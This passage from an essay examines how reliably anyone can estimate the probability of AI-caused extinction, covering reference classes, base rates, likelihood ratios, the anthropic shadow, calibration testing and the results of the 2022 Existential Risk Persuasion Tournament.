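Some accounts of probability avoid the need to choose a reference class. De Finetti allowed any coherent set of credences, so his followers need not consult a class. In Popper's later account, propensities belong to the whole situation on a single occasion, so there is no class to choose. Hájek calls accounts like these "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why anyone should use probabilities to guide decisions. In Devanesan's example, someone can coherently be 99% confident that the sun will explode tomorrow, but nobody should make plans based on that confidence.

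Hájek separates two questions about Smith's probability of harm in Madeira. The metaphysical question is what that probability really is, given that different reference classes yield different answers. He thinks this question is resolved if we accept that a probability is always relative to some condition. Smith has one probability of harm given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, much as a passenger can be still relative to the train and moving relative to the ground. The epistemological question is which of these probabilities Smith should act on, and Hájek concedes that this remains a problem.

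*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". It argues that people construct probabilities, so there is no single true value that the right reference class would give. Even if that is right, someone deciding what to do about AI still has to choose which constructed probability to use. The probability of AI-caused extinction given that AI is a technology can be very different from the probability given that AI may outsmart us.

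### Base rates from 0% to 100%

The economist Tyler Cowen compares AI with fire, the printing press and fossil fuels. He argues that nobody at the start of those technologies foresaw the changes they would bring, and that people were right to go ahead. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that the base rate depends on which events one counts. If people have made about a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and humanity survived them all, the base rate for inventions that kill everyone is about 0%. But one could also count the times a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one in the human family, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*. Alexander puts these at about a dozen and says the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which makes the base rate about 100%. Members of the online forum LessWrong call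 this exchange "reference class tennis".

Alexander offers both counts as illustrations, and both are weak. Biologists give a population a new name once it has changed enough over many generations, so an older species can disappear from the record without anyone wiping it out. Several early human species also lived at the same time, and modern humans interbred with Neanderthals. The hundred inventions are a poor comparison because most of them, like the printing press, could not have killed everyone. Following Reichenbach, we could narrow the class to inventions that could kill hundreds of millions of people, which leaves nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and perhaps a few others. If we narrow it again, to inventions that can make plans and carry them out, only AI is left.

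Another proposed comparison class is the extinction of species. Judging from fossils, a typical mammal species lasts something like a million years, which gives it roughly a 0.01% chance of dying out in any one century. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI-caused extinction by 2100 is about fifty times what this rate implies for the same period, and the AI experts' 3% is nearly four hundred times. The rate may be too high for humans, who are far more numerous and widespread than most mammals. It may also be far too low for AI risk, because the worry is that humans would meet something more capable than themselves, and species that have met humans have often fared much worse than the average mammal.

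The base rate for mass deaths depends on how quickly the deaths must occur. Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death fall in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, so at least two of the ten centuries between 1000 and 2000 contained a disaster that killed over 10% of humanity, a base rate of 20% per century. But those deaths took decades. Under the LEAP question's five-year limit, perhaps no recorded disaster counts, which would make the base rate 0%.

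| Reference class | What happened | Rough base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major inventions since agriculture | None of about 100 killed humanity | 0% per invention |
| More intelligent successor species | About 12 of 12 replaced their predecessors | 100% per succession |
| Mammal species | A typical species lasts about a million years | 0.01% per century |
| Centuries from 1000 to 2000, deaths spread over decades | At least 2 of 10 had a disaster that killed over 10% of humanity | 20% per century |
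| The same centuries, deaths within five years | Perhaps none of 10 did | 0% per century |

These rates are in different units, and converting them involves more choices. To turn a rate per invention into a probability by 2100, a forecaster would have to decide whether AI is one invention or whether each new generation of models counts separately. None of the disasters in the last two rows was a technological accident. No industrial accident has killed anywhere near 800 million people, so forecasters would have to extrapolate a base rate for accidents of that size from much smaller ones, as astronomers do with asteroid impacts.

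Past economic transformations, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, form an even smaller class. Humanity survived both, but two cases provide almost no evidence about a risk of a few percent. They are more useful for judging how much a technology can change the way people work and live.

Skeptics of AI risk also point to past predictions of doom, such as Malthus's prediction of mass starvation. In a version of the argument quoted on Astral Codex Ten, AI safety advocates worried about AI systems of a certain size and then about systems ten times larger, and both turned out to be safe. Such a record is a fair reason to trust those forecasters less, but it is weaker evidence about the next system, because a bridge that has held a car and then a truck may still collapse under a train. Past predictions of extinction are also a biased reference class. Any list of those whose dates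 have passed can contain only failures, since nobody would be around to record a success, so its base rate would be 0% however dangerous the technologies had been.

### Is anything similar enough?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three of these classes: animal extinctions, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. They argue that none of these is evidence about what they see as the main uncertainties, which are whether people will develop superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

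They accept imperfect matches and describe a spectrum of similarity. At one end is a coin toss, where past tosses are a very reliable guide to the next. Car accidents come next. Two insurers using different data might reach estimates about 20% apart, which is good enough for their business. Geopolitical events are harder to predict from past cases, and AI-caused extinction is harder still.

Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock's defense of using reference classes for events that seem unique. His example was Grexit, Greece's possible departure from the eurozone. No country had left the eurozone as of 2015, so there was no direct precedent. But Tetlock pointed out that Grexit could count as a failed negotiation, a country's withdrawal from an international agreement or, more narrowly still, a forced currency conversion. He made the same argument about the collapse of the Soviet Union and the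 Arab Spring.

Tetlock's labels do not yet give base rates. To get one from a list of failed negotiations, a forecaster would also have to count the negotiations that succeeded. For Greece that is feasible, because governments and their creditors have negotiated many times and sometimes failed. The forecaster would have some evidence for choosing one class over another, and could check whether the chosen class had given accurate forecasts for other countries.

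Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, suggest placing large-scale risks on a continuum from white swans, which are familiar, to black swans, which are wholly unforeseen. They put the COVID-19 pandemic near the white end, because microbiology textbooks had warned of such a pandemic twenty years earlier. People have also warned for decades about losing control of a superintelligent AI, but their warnings rest on arguments, whereas microbiologists could also point to earlier pandemics.

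Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument here. Tetlock shows that a forecaster can find useful comparisons for an event with no exact precedent, but not that every event has them. The classes proposed for AI catastrophe lack the most important feature, a technology that can pursue goals against its makers' wishes. None of the hundred inventions could do this. The successor species come closest, but nobody designed or trained them, and their predecessors could not test them or switch them off. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models the effect of AI on economic growth and human survival, likewise finds "no historical precedents or even close analogies" from which to infer a probability.

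Loose comparisons can still be useful. A forecaster on Metaculus notes that a nuclear war would differ from conventional wars in important ways but would probably escalate similarly, and thinks earlier technologies can be instructive about superintelligent AI in the same way. The forecaster adds that a comparison becomes less useful for estimating a base rate as the resemblance weakens. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that past breakthroughs and disasters offer qualitative lessons, but they object to deriving a probability from them that a government could use to justify costly policies.

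The lack of a good reference class also undermines low estimates. If past inventions are not evidence about superintelligent AI, the fact that none of them killed everyone is no comfort. Alexander illustrates this by imagining that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. No such ship has ever arrived, so there is no base rate, but few people would conclude that the danger is negligible. In the same post, he estimated a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction. He says that he reached this figure by thinking about the question at length, and that anyone who favors one base rate over another should argue for that choice. The estimate then depends mostly on that argument and little on the base rate.

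### What many cases can settle

Forecasters are better off when they face the same problem thousands of times. Hospitals, for example, use statistical models to predict which patients will have to return soon after discharge. Every patient belongs to many classes, as Alfred does, and two models can put the same patient's risk at very different levels. But Roth and Tolbert show that two models that fit the data equally well cannot keep disagreeing about a large share of patients, because the patients they disagree about form a reference class of their own.

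Suppose models A and B both look accurate for every class of patient the hospital has checked, including men, women, diabetics and people over seventy. The hospital finds the past patients for whom the two predictions differ by more than, say, five percentage points. It splits them into those for whom A predicted the higher risk and those for whom B did, and keeps the larger group. Say this group has 2,000 patients, for whom A predicted an average risk of 30% and B an average of 10%. If 560 of them came back, the true rate was 28%, and B was 18 points too low. If 400 came back, the rate was 20%, and both models were off by ten points. No rate can be close to both 30% and 10%, so at least one model is wrong about this group.

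The hospital can then repair model B by raising its prediction by 18 points for each of these patients, which lowers B's average Brier score for the group by 0.18², or about 0.03. The hospital then compares the models again, finds the patients on whom they still disagree, and repeats the process. Every repair lowers a Brier score, and a Brier score can't fall below zero, so the repairs must eventually stop. By then the two models give similar predictions for almost all patients, and both are at least as accurate as before.

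Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 cases are enough for this if both models start with a Brier score of at most 0.1. With that many cases, we can be 95% confident that the models will end up within five points of each other for 95% of people. The number does not grow with the amount of information recorded about each person. A large insurer or health system could supply this much data.

The method fails for a single patient. Suppose A gives her a 30% risk and B gives her 10%. The frequency in her class of one can only be 0% or 100%, as with a coin tossed once, so it would not match even a perfect model. Roth and Tolbert therefore say that the problem shrinks for predictions in bulk but remains for individual ones.

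The AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are like two models' conflicting predictions for one patient. Separating them would take a very large number of comparable cases. The two figures are less than three points apart, so they already count as agreeing under a five-point margin. With a two-point margin and agreement required for 98% of cases, the number needed under Roth and Tolbert's formula is roughly 840,000, but there will be only one case of AI either causing extinction by 2100 or not.

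## How much can outcomes reveal about a small probability?

We can check a forecast of an AI catastrophe against only one outcome, but that is enough to calculate how strongly the outcome supports one forecast over another. Suppose Dana gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 10% and Eli gives it 0.1%. If no catastrophe happens, Eli gave that outcome 99.9% and Dana gave it 90%, so it was 0.999 / 0.9 = 1.11 times as probable on Eli's forecast. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio. If a catastrophe happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.001 = 100 in Dana's favour.

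You multiply your earlier odds by the likelihood ratio to get your new odds. Someone who started with 50% credence in each of Dana's and Eli's forecasts would raise their credence in Eli's to only 52.6% if 2100 came without a catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, they would raise their credence in Dana's to 99%.

Even if Eli had said 0%, the ratio after a century without a catastrophe would have been only 1 / 0.9, or 1.11. In general, if an event with a forecast of p does not happen, the ratio against that forecast is at most 1 / (1 − p).

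| Higher forecast | Lower forecast | If it does not happen, ratio in favour of the lower | If it happens, ratio in favour of the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.11 | 100 |
| 3% | 0.38% | 1.03 | 7.9 |
| 70% | 0.1% | 3.33 | 700 |

The second row uses the medians for AI-caused extinction from the 2022 tournament. Humanity's survival to 2100 would barely help anyone choose between the AI experts' median and the superforecasters'. The third row shows that an outcome can count more heavily against a high estimate. Williams's 70% within three years would become considerably less credible if the three years passed safely without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

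Even decades without a catastrophe can be only weak evidence that the probability is very small. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year and Eli thinks it is 0.01%. The chance of thirty years without a catastrophe is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, if Dana is right and 0.9999³⁰, or 99.7%, if Eli is right. Thirty such years would therefore favour Eli's estimate by a factor of only 1.35. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe for that factor to reach 20.

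Very long records can be decisive. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used the age of our species, about 200,000 years, to estimate the natural risk of human extinction. Thomas (2024) revisits their calculation in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. The record favours a risk of one in a hundred million per year over a risk of one in 14,000 by about a million to one. This assumes a constant yearly risk, which is more plausible for volcanoes and asteroids than for AI. If Dana thinks AI will become dangerous only once it can outwit people, she and Eli agree about all the years before that, and those years are not evidence for either view.

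### Warnings that people heed

The absence of a catastrophe is even weaker evidence if people took precautions. Suppose Dana's 10% forecast assumed that nobody would act, and she thinks serious safety work would cut the risk to 1%. Governments and companies then do the work, and no catastrophe happens. Dana gave this outcome a 99% chance and Eli gave it 99.9%, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.01. The outcome fits Dana's view that the precautions worked almost as well as it fits Eli's view that they were unnecessary.

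A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses an asteroid example to explain the difficulty. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would try to deflect it, which lowers the probability of extinction. If we were certain they would succeed, that probability would be near 0%, but they would still need to deflect the asteroid. For decisions about precautions, the useful figure is the risk without them.

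Dana could avoid some of this trouble by publishing two forecasts, one for a world that takes precautions and one for a world that does not, but at most one of them could be checked against what happens. The commenter also doubts that anyone can define the second world for AI. Climate scientists can describe a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but AI companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. A forecast can still include whatever precautions people are likely to take, as the LEAP question does, so the commenter goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI risk. However, the outcome of such a forecast can't show how dangerous AI would have been without those precautions.

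### Would anyone be left to count?

If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to collect the 100-to-1 evidence in Dana's favour, so it is unclear whether our survival so far should count as evidence at all.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that records of the past make deadly events look rarer than they are. Suppose that in any million years there is a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 200 planets like Earth, 100 would have an eruption, and people would survive on ten of them. Together with the 100 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 110 planets with scientists on them. Only ten of these, or 9%, would have traces of an eruption, so the record would understate the true chance by a factor of 5.5.

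The gap grows as eruptions get deadlier. If nobody could survive one, scientists everywhere would find no eruptions in their past, however frequent eruptions were. The anthropic shadow is the set of events that we could not find in our past because they would have prevented us from existing. For events that would certainly wipe us out, Ćirković and colleagues say we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They recommend evidence that does not depend on our survival, such as surveys of nearby stars for any that might pass close enough to throw the Earth out of its orbit. Their paper is mainly about natural hazards, but the same reasoning seems to apply to AI.

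Thomas accepts that survivors will usually find fewer eruptions than the true chance would lead us to expect. But he thinks the calculation is incomplete without the fact that survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. Suppose life has lasted for eleven periods of a million years each, and the rocks show one eruption. We want to compare the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 with the hypothesis that it is 1/11.

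The chance of surviving a period is 55% if eruptions have a chance of 1/2, and about 92% if they have a chance of 1/11. Over eleven periods, the chance of survival is 0.14% on the first hypothesis and 39% on the second, so survival alone favours the second by about 281 to 1. Among survivors, the probability of a geological record with a single eruption in eleven periods is 38.6% on the first hypothesis and 9.9% on the second. The record therefore favours the first by 3.9 to 1, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. Together, survival and the record favour 1/11 by 281 / 3.9, or about 72 to 1. One head in eleven coin tosses would favour a 1/11 chance of heads over 1/2 by exactly the same ratio, even though nobody's survival is at stake.

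A commenter on the forum post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* makes a similar point with a biased coin and a blue tile that may be painted red if the coin ever lands heads. Once we have counted the heads, the tile's color gives no further evidence about the coin.

One objection is that the coin-tosser would exist whatever happened, while we would not. Thomas answers with Jill, a Martian who would exist regardless of what happened on Earth. She studies Earth's rocks and can clearly treat the record like a series of coin tosses. Jack, who lives on Earth, can know everything Jill knows about its history. He also knows that he is Jack, but that is not evidence about volcanoes. The most disputed step is treating the chance of an eruption like the chance of heads, even though eruptions affect how many people ever live. Some philosophers think that in such cases learning which person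 you are should change your probabilities. Thomas expects disagreement, but he argues that our ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on how many people a coin toss brings into existence.

Thomas has the better case, because what we should believe depends on our evidence, and a planet's long survival without disaster is evidence that disasters are rare. For AI, the disagreement makes little difference. Thirty years without a catastrophe would favour Eli by only 1.35 to 1 if Thomas is right, and would favour neither forecaster if the anthropic shadow removes all the evidence.

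### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

One outcome reveals very little, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that checking Dana's and Eli's forecasts of many other unlikely events doesn't help either, at least for spotting people who exaggerate tiny risks.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F and G would have to answer around a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better log score, and around a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that a forecaster's habit of overestimating tiny risks is "empirically undetectable".

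These figures are so large because F and G forecast different sets of events. Each forecaster's total score then depends heavily on luck, mostly from events with middling probabilities, which makes G's small errors hard to detect. If F and G forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, because they give the same probability for 99% of the events and get the same score on those whatever happens. Any difference between their scores comes from the other 1%.

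The calculation below keeps all the assumptions in their essay except that one, but it does not appear there. The floor is e, which is 0.01 for G, and the calculation covers only questions whose true probability p is below e.

1. If the event happens, G's log score is better than F's by ln(e/p). If it does not happen, F's is better by about e − p.
2. F's expected lead on a question is therefore about (e − p) − p × ln(e/p). Averaged over all values of p between 0 and e, this comes to e/4.
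3. The average of the squared lead, which measures the noise, also comes to about e/4. Nearly all of it is due to the few events that happen.
4. After n such questions, F's expected lead is ne/4, with a standard deviation of √(ne)/2.
5. For F to be ahead with 95% probability, the expected lead must be 1.645 standard deviations. This requires √(ne) = 3.29, so n = 10.8/e.

With a floor of 1%, that is about 1,080 questions. If we can't tell which questions fall below the floor and have to use all of them, only a fraction e will be relevant, so the total rises to 10.8/e², or about 108,000. For the Brier score, the same steps give an expected lead of e²/3 and an average squared lead of e³/3, so we would need 8.1/e relevant questions, or 8.1/e² in all.

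| Score | Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Same questions | Same questions, only those below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | about 100 million | about 108,000 | about 1,080 |
| Brier | about 1 trillion | about 81,000 | about 810 |

These are slight underestimates. Step 5 assumes that F's total lead follows a bell curve, which is a rough approximation when only about five of the 1,080 events will happen. An exact calculation raises the log-score figures by about a quarter.

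A checker can find the relevant questions without knowing the true probabilities, by choosing those to which G assigns 1% and F assigns less. A thousand such questions is a lot, but a large forecasting platform could collect them. For comparison, according to the post *the forecasting proficiency test*, it takes on the order of a hundred questions to tell good forecasters from weaker ones on ordinary topics.

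Gross exaggeration is easier to detect than G's errors in the thought experiment, most of which are small, such as saying 1% when the truth is 0.5%. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and another gives each of them one in a million. If the second is right, almost certainly none of the events will happen, and that result would favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1. Dana and Eli needed 300 quiet years to get evidence that strong, but 300 separate questions could all settle in the same year.

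The essay is right that scores can penalize underestimates more than overestimates. If the true probability is 1%, a forecaster who says one in a million loses an average of 0.082 on the log score. If the two numbers are swapped, the loss is only 0.010. The Brier score penalizes the two errors equally. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end. As a note to their essay acknowledges, the best report is the average, but the average can be far above the typical estimate. Someone who is 90% sure that a risk is 0.01% and 10% sure that it is 10% should report about 1%, a hundred times the figure she thinks most likely. Her 1% is an honest forecast, though it might look like G's floor, and if she has weighed the two possibilities well, a long record will support it.

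The harder problem is whether we can learn anything about AI from the thousand questions. They would have to be about events whose outcomes we would know soon, such as bank failures, coups or accidents at chemical plants. If we find that G answers 1% to all of them regardless of the true risk, we have some reason to suspect that his 1% for AI extinction is a habit too. But if he reached that figure by thinking about AI in particular, his record on bank failures is much less relevant.

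### Testing forecasts of unlike events

We can still test forecasts of very different events together. Dawid's theorem on the calibration of coherent forecasters, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), does not require the events to have anything in common.

A checker can select forecasts to test using any rule that decides whether to include an event before its outcome is known. The checker then compares the average probability the forecaster gave to the selected events with the proportion that happened. A coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that these two numbers will converge as the set grows. If the rule could use an event's own outcome, the checker could discredit any forecaster by selecting only events that did not happen.

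Suppose a forecaster gives small probabilities, averaging 1.5%, to 400 unrelated events, including a coup, a dam failure and a surprise election result. She expects about six to happen. If twenty do, something is wrong with her forecasts, even though no two of the events were alike. If the events were independent and her probabilities correct, the chance of twenty or more happening would be below one in a hundred thousand.

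Checkers can use test sets to catch forecasters who, like Ben, are calibrated but give the same probability every day. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day and one forecaster always says 50%. A checker who selects only the odd days will find that it rained on all of them. The rule for selecting days can use anything the forecaster knew at the time, so a checker could look only at Tuesdays that followed two wet days.

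Dawid calls forecasts valid if they rest on a given body of information and pass every test that uses that information. He proved that if two forecasters both give valid forecasts from the same information, their forecasts must converge. This is because, as with the two hospital models, if one forecaster kept giving probabilities at least five percentage points higher than the other's, a checker could put those events into a test set, and at least one of the two would fail.

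Dawid's forecasters must come to agree, as the two people watching the same coin did after many tosses, even though the forecasters' events never repeat. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, Dawid (1985) suggests that we can treat the probabilities they agree on as objective, relative to the information they used.

The theorem can't settle the argument between 3% and 0.38%, partly because the agreement comes only in the long run and the tests put no limit on any single forecast. A forecaster with a valid record on a million questions could raise her probability of extinction from 0.38% to 70% and move her overall average by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

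The two groups in the tournament may also have had different information. Someone who knows only that it rained yesterday might correctly give rain a 40% chance on each of a hundred days. A meteorologist with satellite pictures might, also correctly, give 10% on some of those days and 90% on others, averaging 40%. If AI experts and superforecasters differ because one group knows something relevant that the other does not, the better-informed forecast is the one to use.

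Forecasters normally get no feedback on AI catastrophes. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that without feedback, forecasters should expect to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 3% chance that advanced AI will be uncontrollable, and that a hundred disasters will all happen if it is and none will if it isn't. She should give each disaster 3%. Her forecasts would be calibrated if three disasters happened, but she expects either none or all hundred. Counting her forecasts as a hundred tests would be a mistake, because they all depend on one uncertain fact.

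### Passing a test without knowing anything

Dawid's tests assume that forecasters report what they believe. Economists and statisticians have found that a forecaster who only wants a good reputation can game the tests surprisingly easily.

Suppose an opponent controls the weather and sees each forecast before he acts. If he makes it rain whenever a forecaster gives a probability of rain below 50%, and keeps it dry otherwise, she can't be calibrated, whatever method she uses. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that she can be calibrated if she chooses her forecasts partly at random and he has to fix the weather before he sees her choice. In the long run, her stated probabilities will then match the frequencies as closely as she likes, even though she knows nothing about the weather.

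One way to do this is to keep a tally. Suppose it has rained on 70 of the 100 days when she said 60%, and on only 50 of the 100 days when she said 61%. She tosses a coin to choose between the two forecasts today. If it rains, 61% would improve her record and 60% would worsen it. If it stays dry, the reverse is true. On average the gain and the loss nearly cancel, whatever her opponent does, so her average error per day shrinks toward zero.

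Tests other than calibration have the same problem. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni 2003) proves that if a test always passes forecasters who know the true probabilities, then someone who knows nothing can also find a way to pass it, whatever happens. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto 2021) gives a simple example, in which a forecaster passes if the actual outcomes were more probable under her forecast than under some benchmark. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions and the benchmark treats each as a coin toss, so that each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers has a probability of 1/1,024. The forecaster picks one set at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. She beats the benchmark unless the set she picked comes up, so she passes about 99.9% of the time.

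She can do this because she is free to announce any probabilities, however strange. Pomatto shows that checkers can sometimes prevent this by accepting only forecasts that fit an agreed theory. If everyone accepts that the ten questions are independent and equally likely to come out yes, she has to name a single probability of yes instead of ruling out one arbitrary set of answers, and she will fail if she guesses badly. But nobody has a theory of AI catastrophe that both sides accept and that limits the probabilities a forecaster can announce.

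*Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) finds that some tests do defeat ignorant forecasters, but that these tests have to use what the forecaster would predict after seeing data that has not yet come in. In practice, a forecaster may also lack the computing power to cheat. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a test that an ignorant forecaster could fool only by solving problems believed to be intractable.

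The most practical defence is to compare forecasters with one another. The woman with the tally can be calibrated and still have a worse Brier score than a meteorologist who answers the same questions, because her forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove in *Comparative testing of experts* that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one within a fixed time. The test doesn't need a theory of how the events come about, but it assumes that one of the experts is informed. If neither the AI experts nor the superforecasters know much about the risk of extinction, a comparison can show only which group was less wrong about the questions that have been resolved.

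## Does skill on ordinary questions carry over to catastrophe estimates?

Superforecasters earned that name by accurately answering questions about world politics that usually settled within a year. Their record is the main reason to trust their 0.38% estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 over the AI experts' 3%. But it is a good reason only if whatever made them accurate about elections and ceasefires also works for an event that is unfamiliar, improbable and decades away.

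Some of the skill might not carry over. Good forecasters look up how often similar things have happened and revise their estimates when the news changes. Neither habit helps much if nothing similar has happened and the outcome won't be known in their lifetimes. Other habits could carry over, such as keeping their probabilities coherent, taking the opposing case seriously and not being swayed by vivid stories.

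### Skill on short questions

In 2011 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, started a tournament in which several teams of forecasters answered the same questions, most of which ran for a few weeks to several months. One team, the Good Judgment Project, called its most accurate members superforecasters. Forecasters who had done well tended to keep doing well, so their success was not just luck.

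*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) studied a second tournament that ran for two seasons of six to eight months. Before any questions had settled, intelligence tests gave some indication of who would be accurate, but past accuracy became a better predictor as results came in.

Himmelstein and colleagues distinguish skill, which is a lasting trait, from performance, which also depends on the task. A basketball player who wins a one-on-one game would probably not win a rematch by the same score, and a different opponent would change the result. On questions that ran for at least twelve weeks, forecasts became steadily more accurate as the end approached, but an estimate of catastrophe by the end of 2100 has nearly 4,000 weeks to run.

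### The 2022 tournament

The figures of 3% and 0.38% come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute designed partly to find out whether short-run accuracy is related to beliefs about distant risks. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about thirty of whom specialized in AI. Hadshar reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, which must be a mistake because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

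*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organizers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and resubmitted their forecasts. The participants had 59 questions to discuss. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For later dates, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

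The experts and superforecasters did not converge, despite the hope that they would by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' judgement. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's summary of the results. When the institute went back to a few of them in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, most kept their forecasts.

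Karger and colleagues find the participants' disagreement puzzling, because people who weighed evidence impartially should have moved closer together after sharing it. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they are less likely to be embarrassed by the result. The participants most worried about AI fit this account. Their forecasts were extreme for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

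If that explanation is right, it weakens the case for transfer on both sides of the argument. Superforecasters may be accurate partly because they know they will be scored, and they don't have that discipline when they make estimates for 2100.

Participants have offered more mundane explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worries about AI more than most, noticed nobody in his groups with substantial machine learning expertise. He thought the organizers had spread the discussion too thinly over the 59 questions. Many of the superforecasters he debated suspected that recent AI progress was hype, like earlier waves of it. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and reading notes that seemed rushed.

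The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement suspects that the experts who agreed to spend months debating the end of the world were more open than most to unorthodox ideas.

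The two groups agreed on questions with plenty of past data. Scott Alexander notes in *The Extinction Tournament* that they gave similar forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They diverged on events that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. So both groups could use a base rate when there was one, but their agreement on those questions doesn't show which group forecasts better without one.

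### Thirty-eight settled questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Those questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The institute now counts 172 questions in the tournament rather than the original 59, presumably because many of the 59 asked about several dates.

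Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is roughly the gap between the middle student and the third-lowest in a class of 100.

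Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but there is no sign that it beat the trend rule.

AI progress surprised both groups. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

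| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio in favour of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| AI's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| AI's score on QuALITY, which asks about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
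| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

AI improved faster than almost anyone in the tournament expected, and that accounts for all four outcomes. They are therefore closer to one test than to four, and a single test of this kind favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

The experts also seem to have expected faster progress in general than the superforecasters did, which made their climate technology forecasts less accurate. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

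The AI results show who was less wrong about the speed of progress, which is only part of the disagreement over extinction. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the two medians fell only from about nine to six. Most of the gap would have remained even if the superforecasters had foreseen every benchmark result.

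*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier contest, run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters were still guessing too low.

Superforecasters have since caught up. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. The institute reports that between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels and the experts' by 0.20. The superforecasters now expect AI that outperforms most skilled professionals at desk work by 2047, three years earlier than the experts do. This suggests that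 superforecasters can learn an unfamiliar subject, but it took several years in which their forecasts kept turning out wrong, and people forecasting extinction get no such corrections.

### What a null result can show

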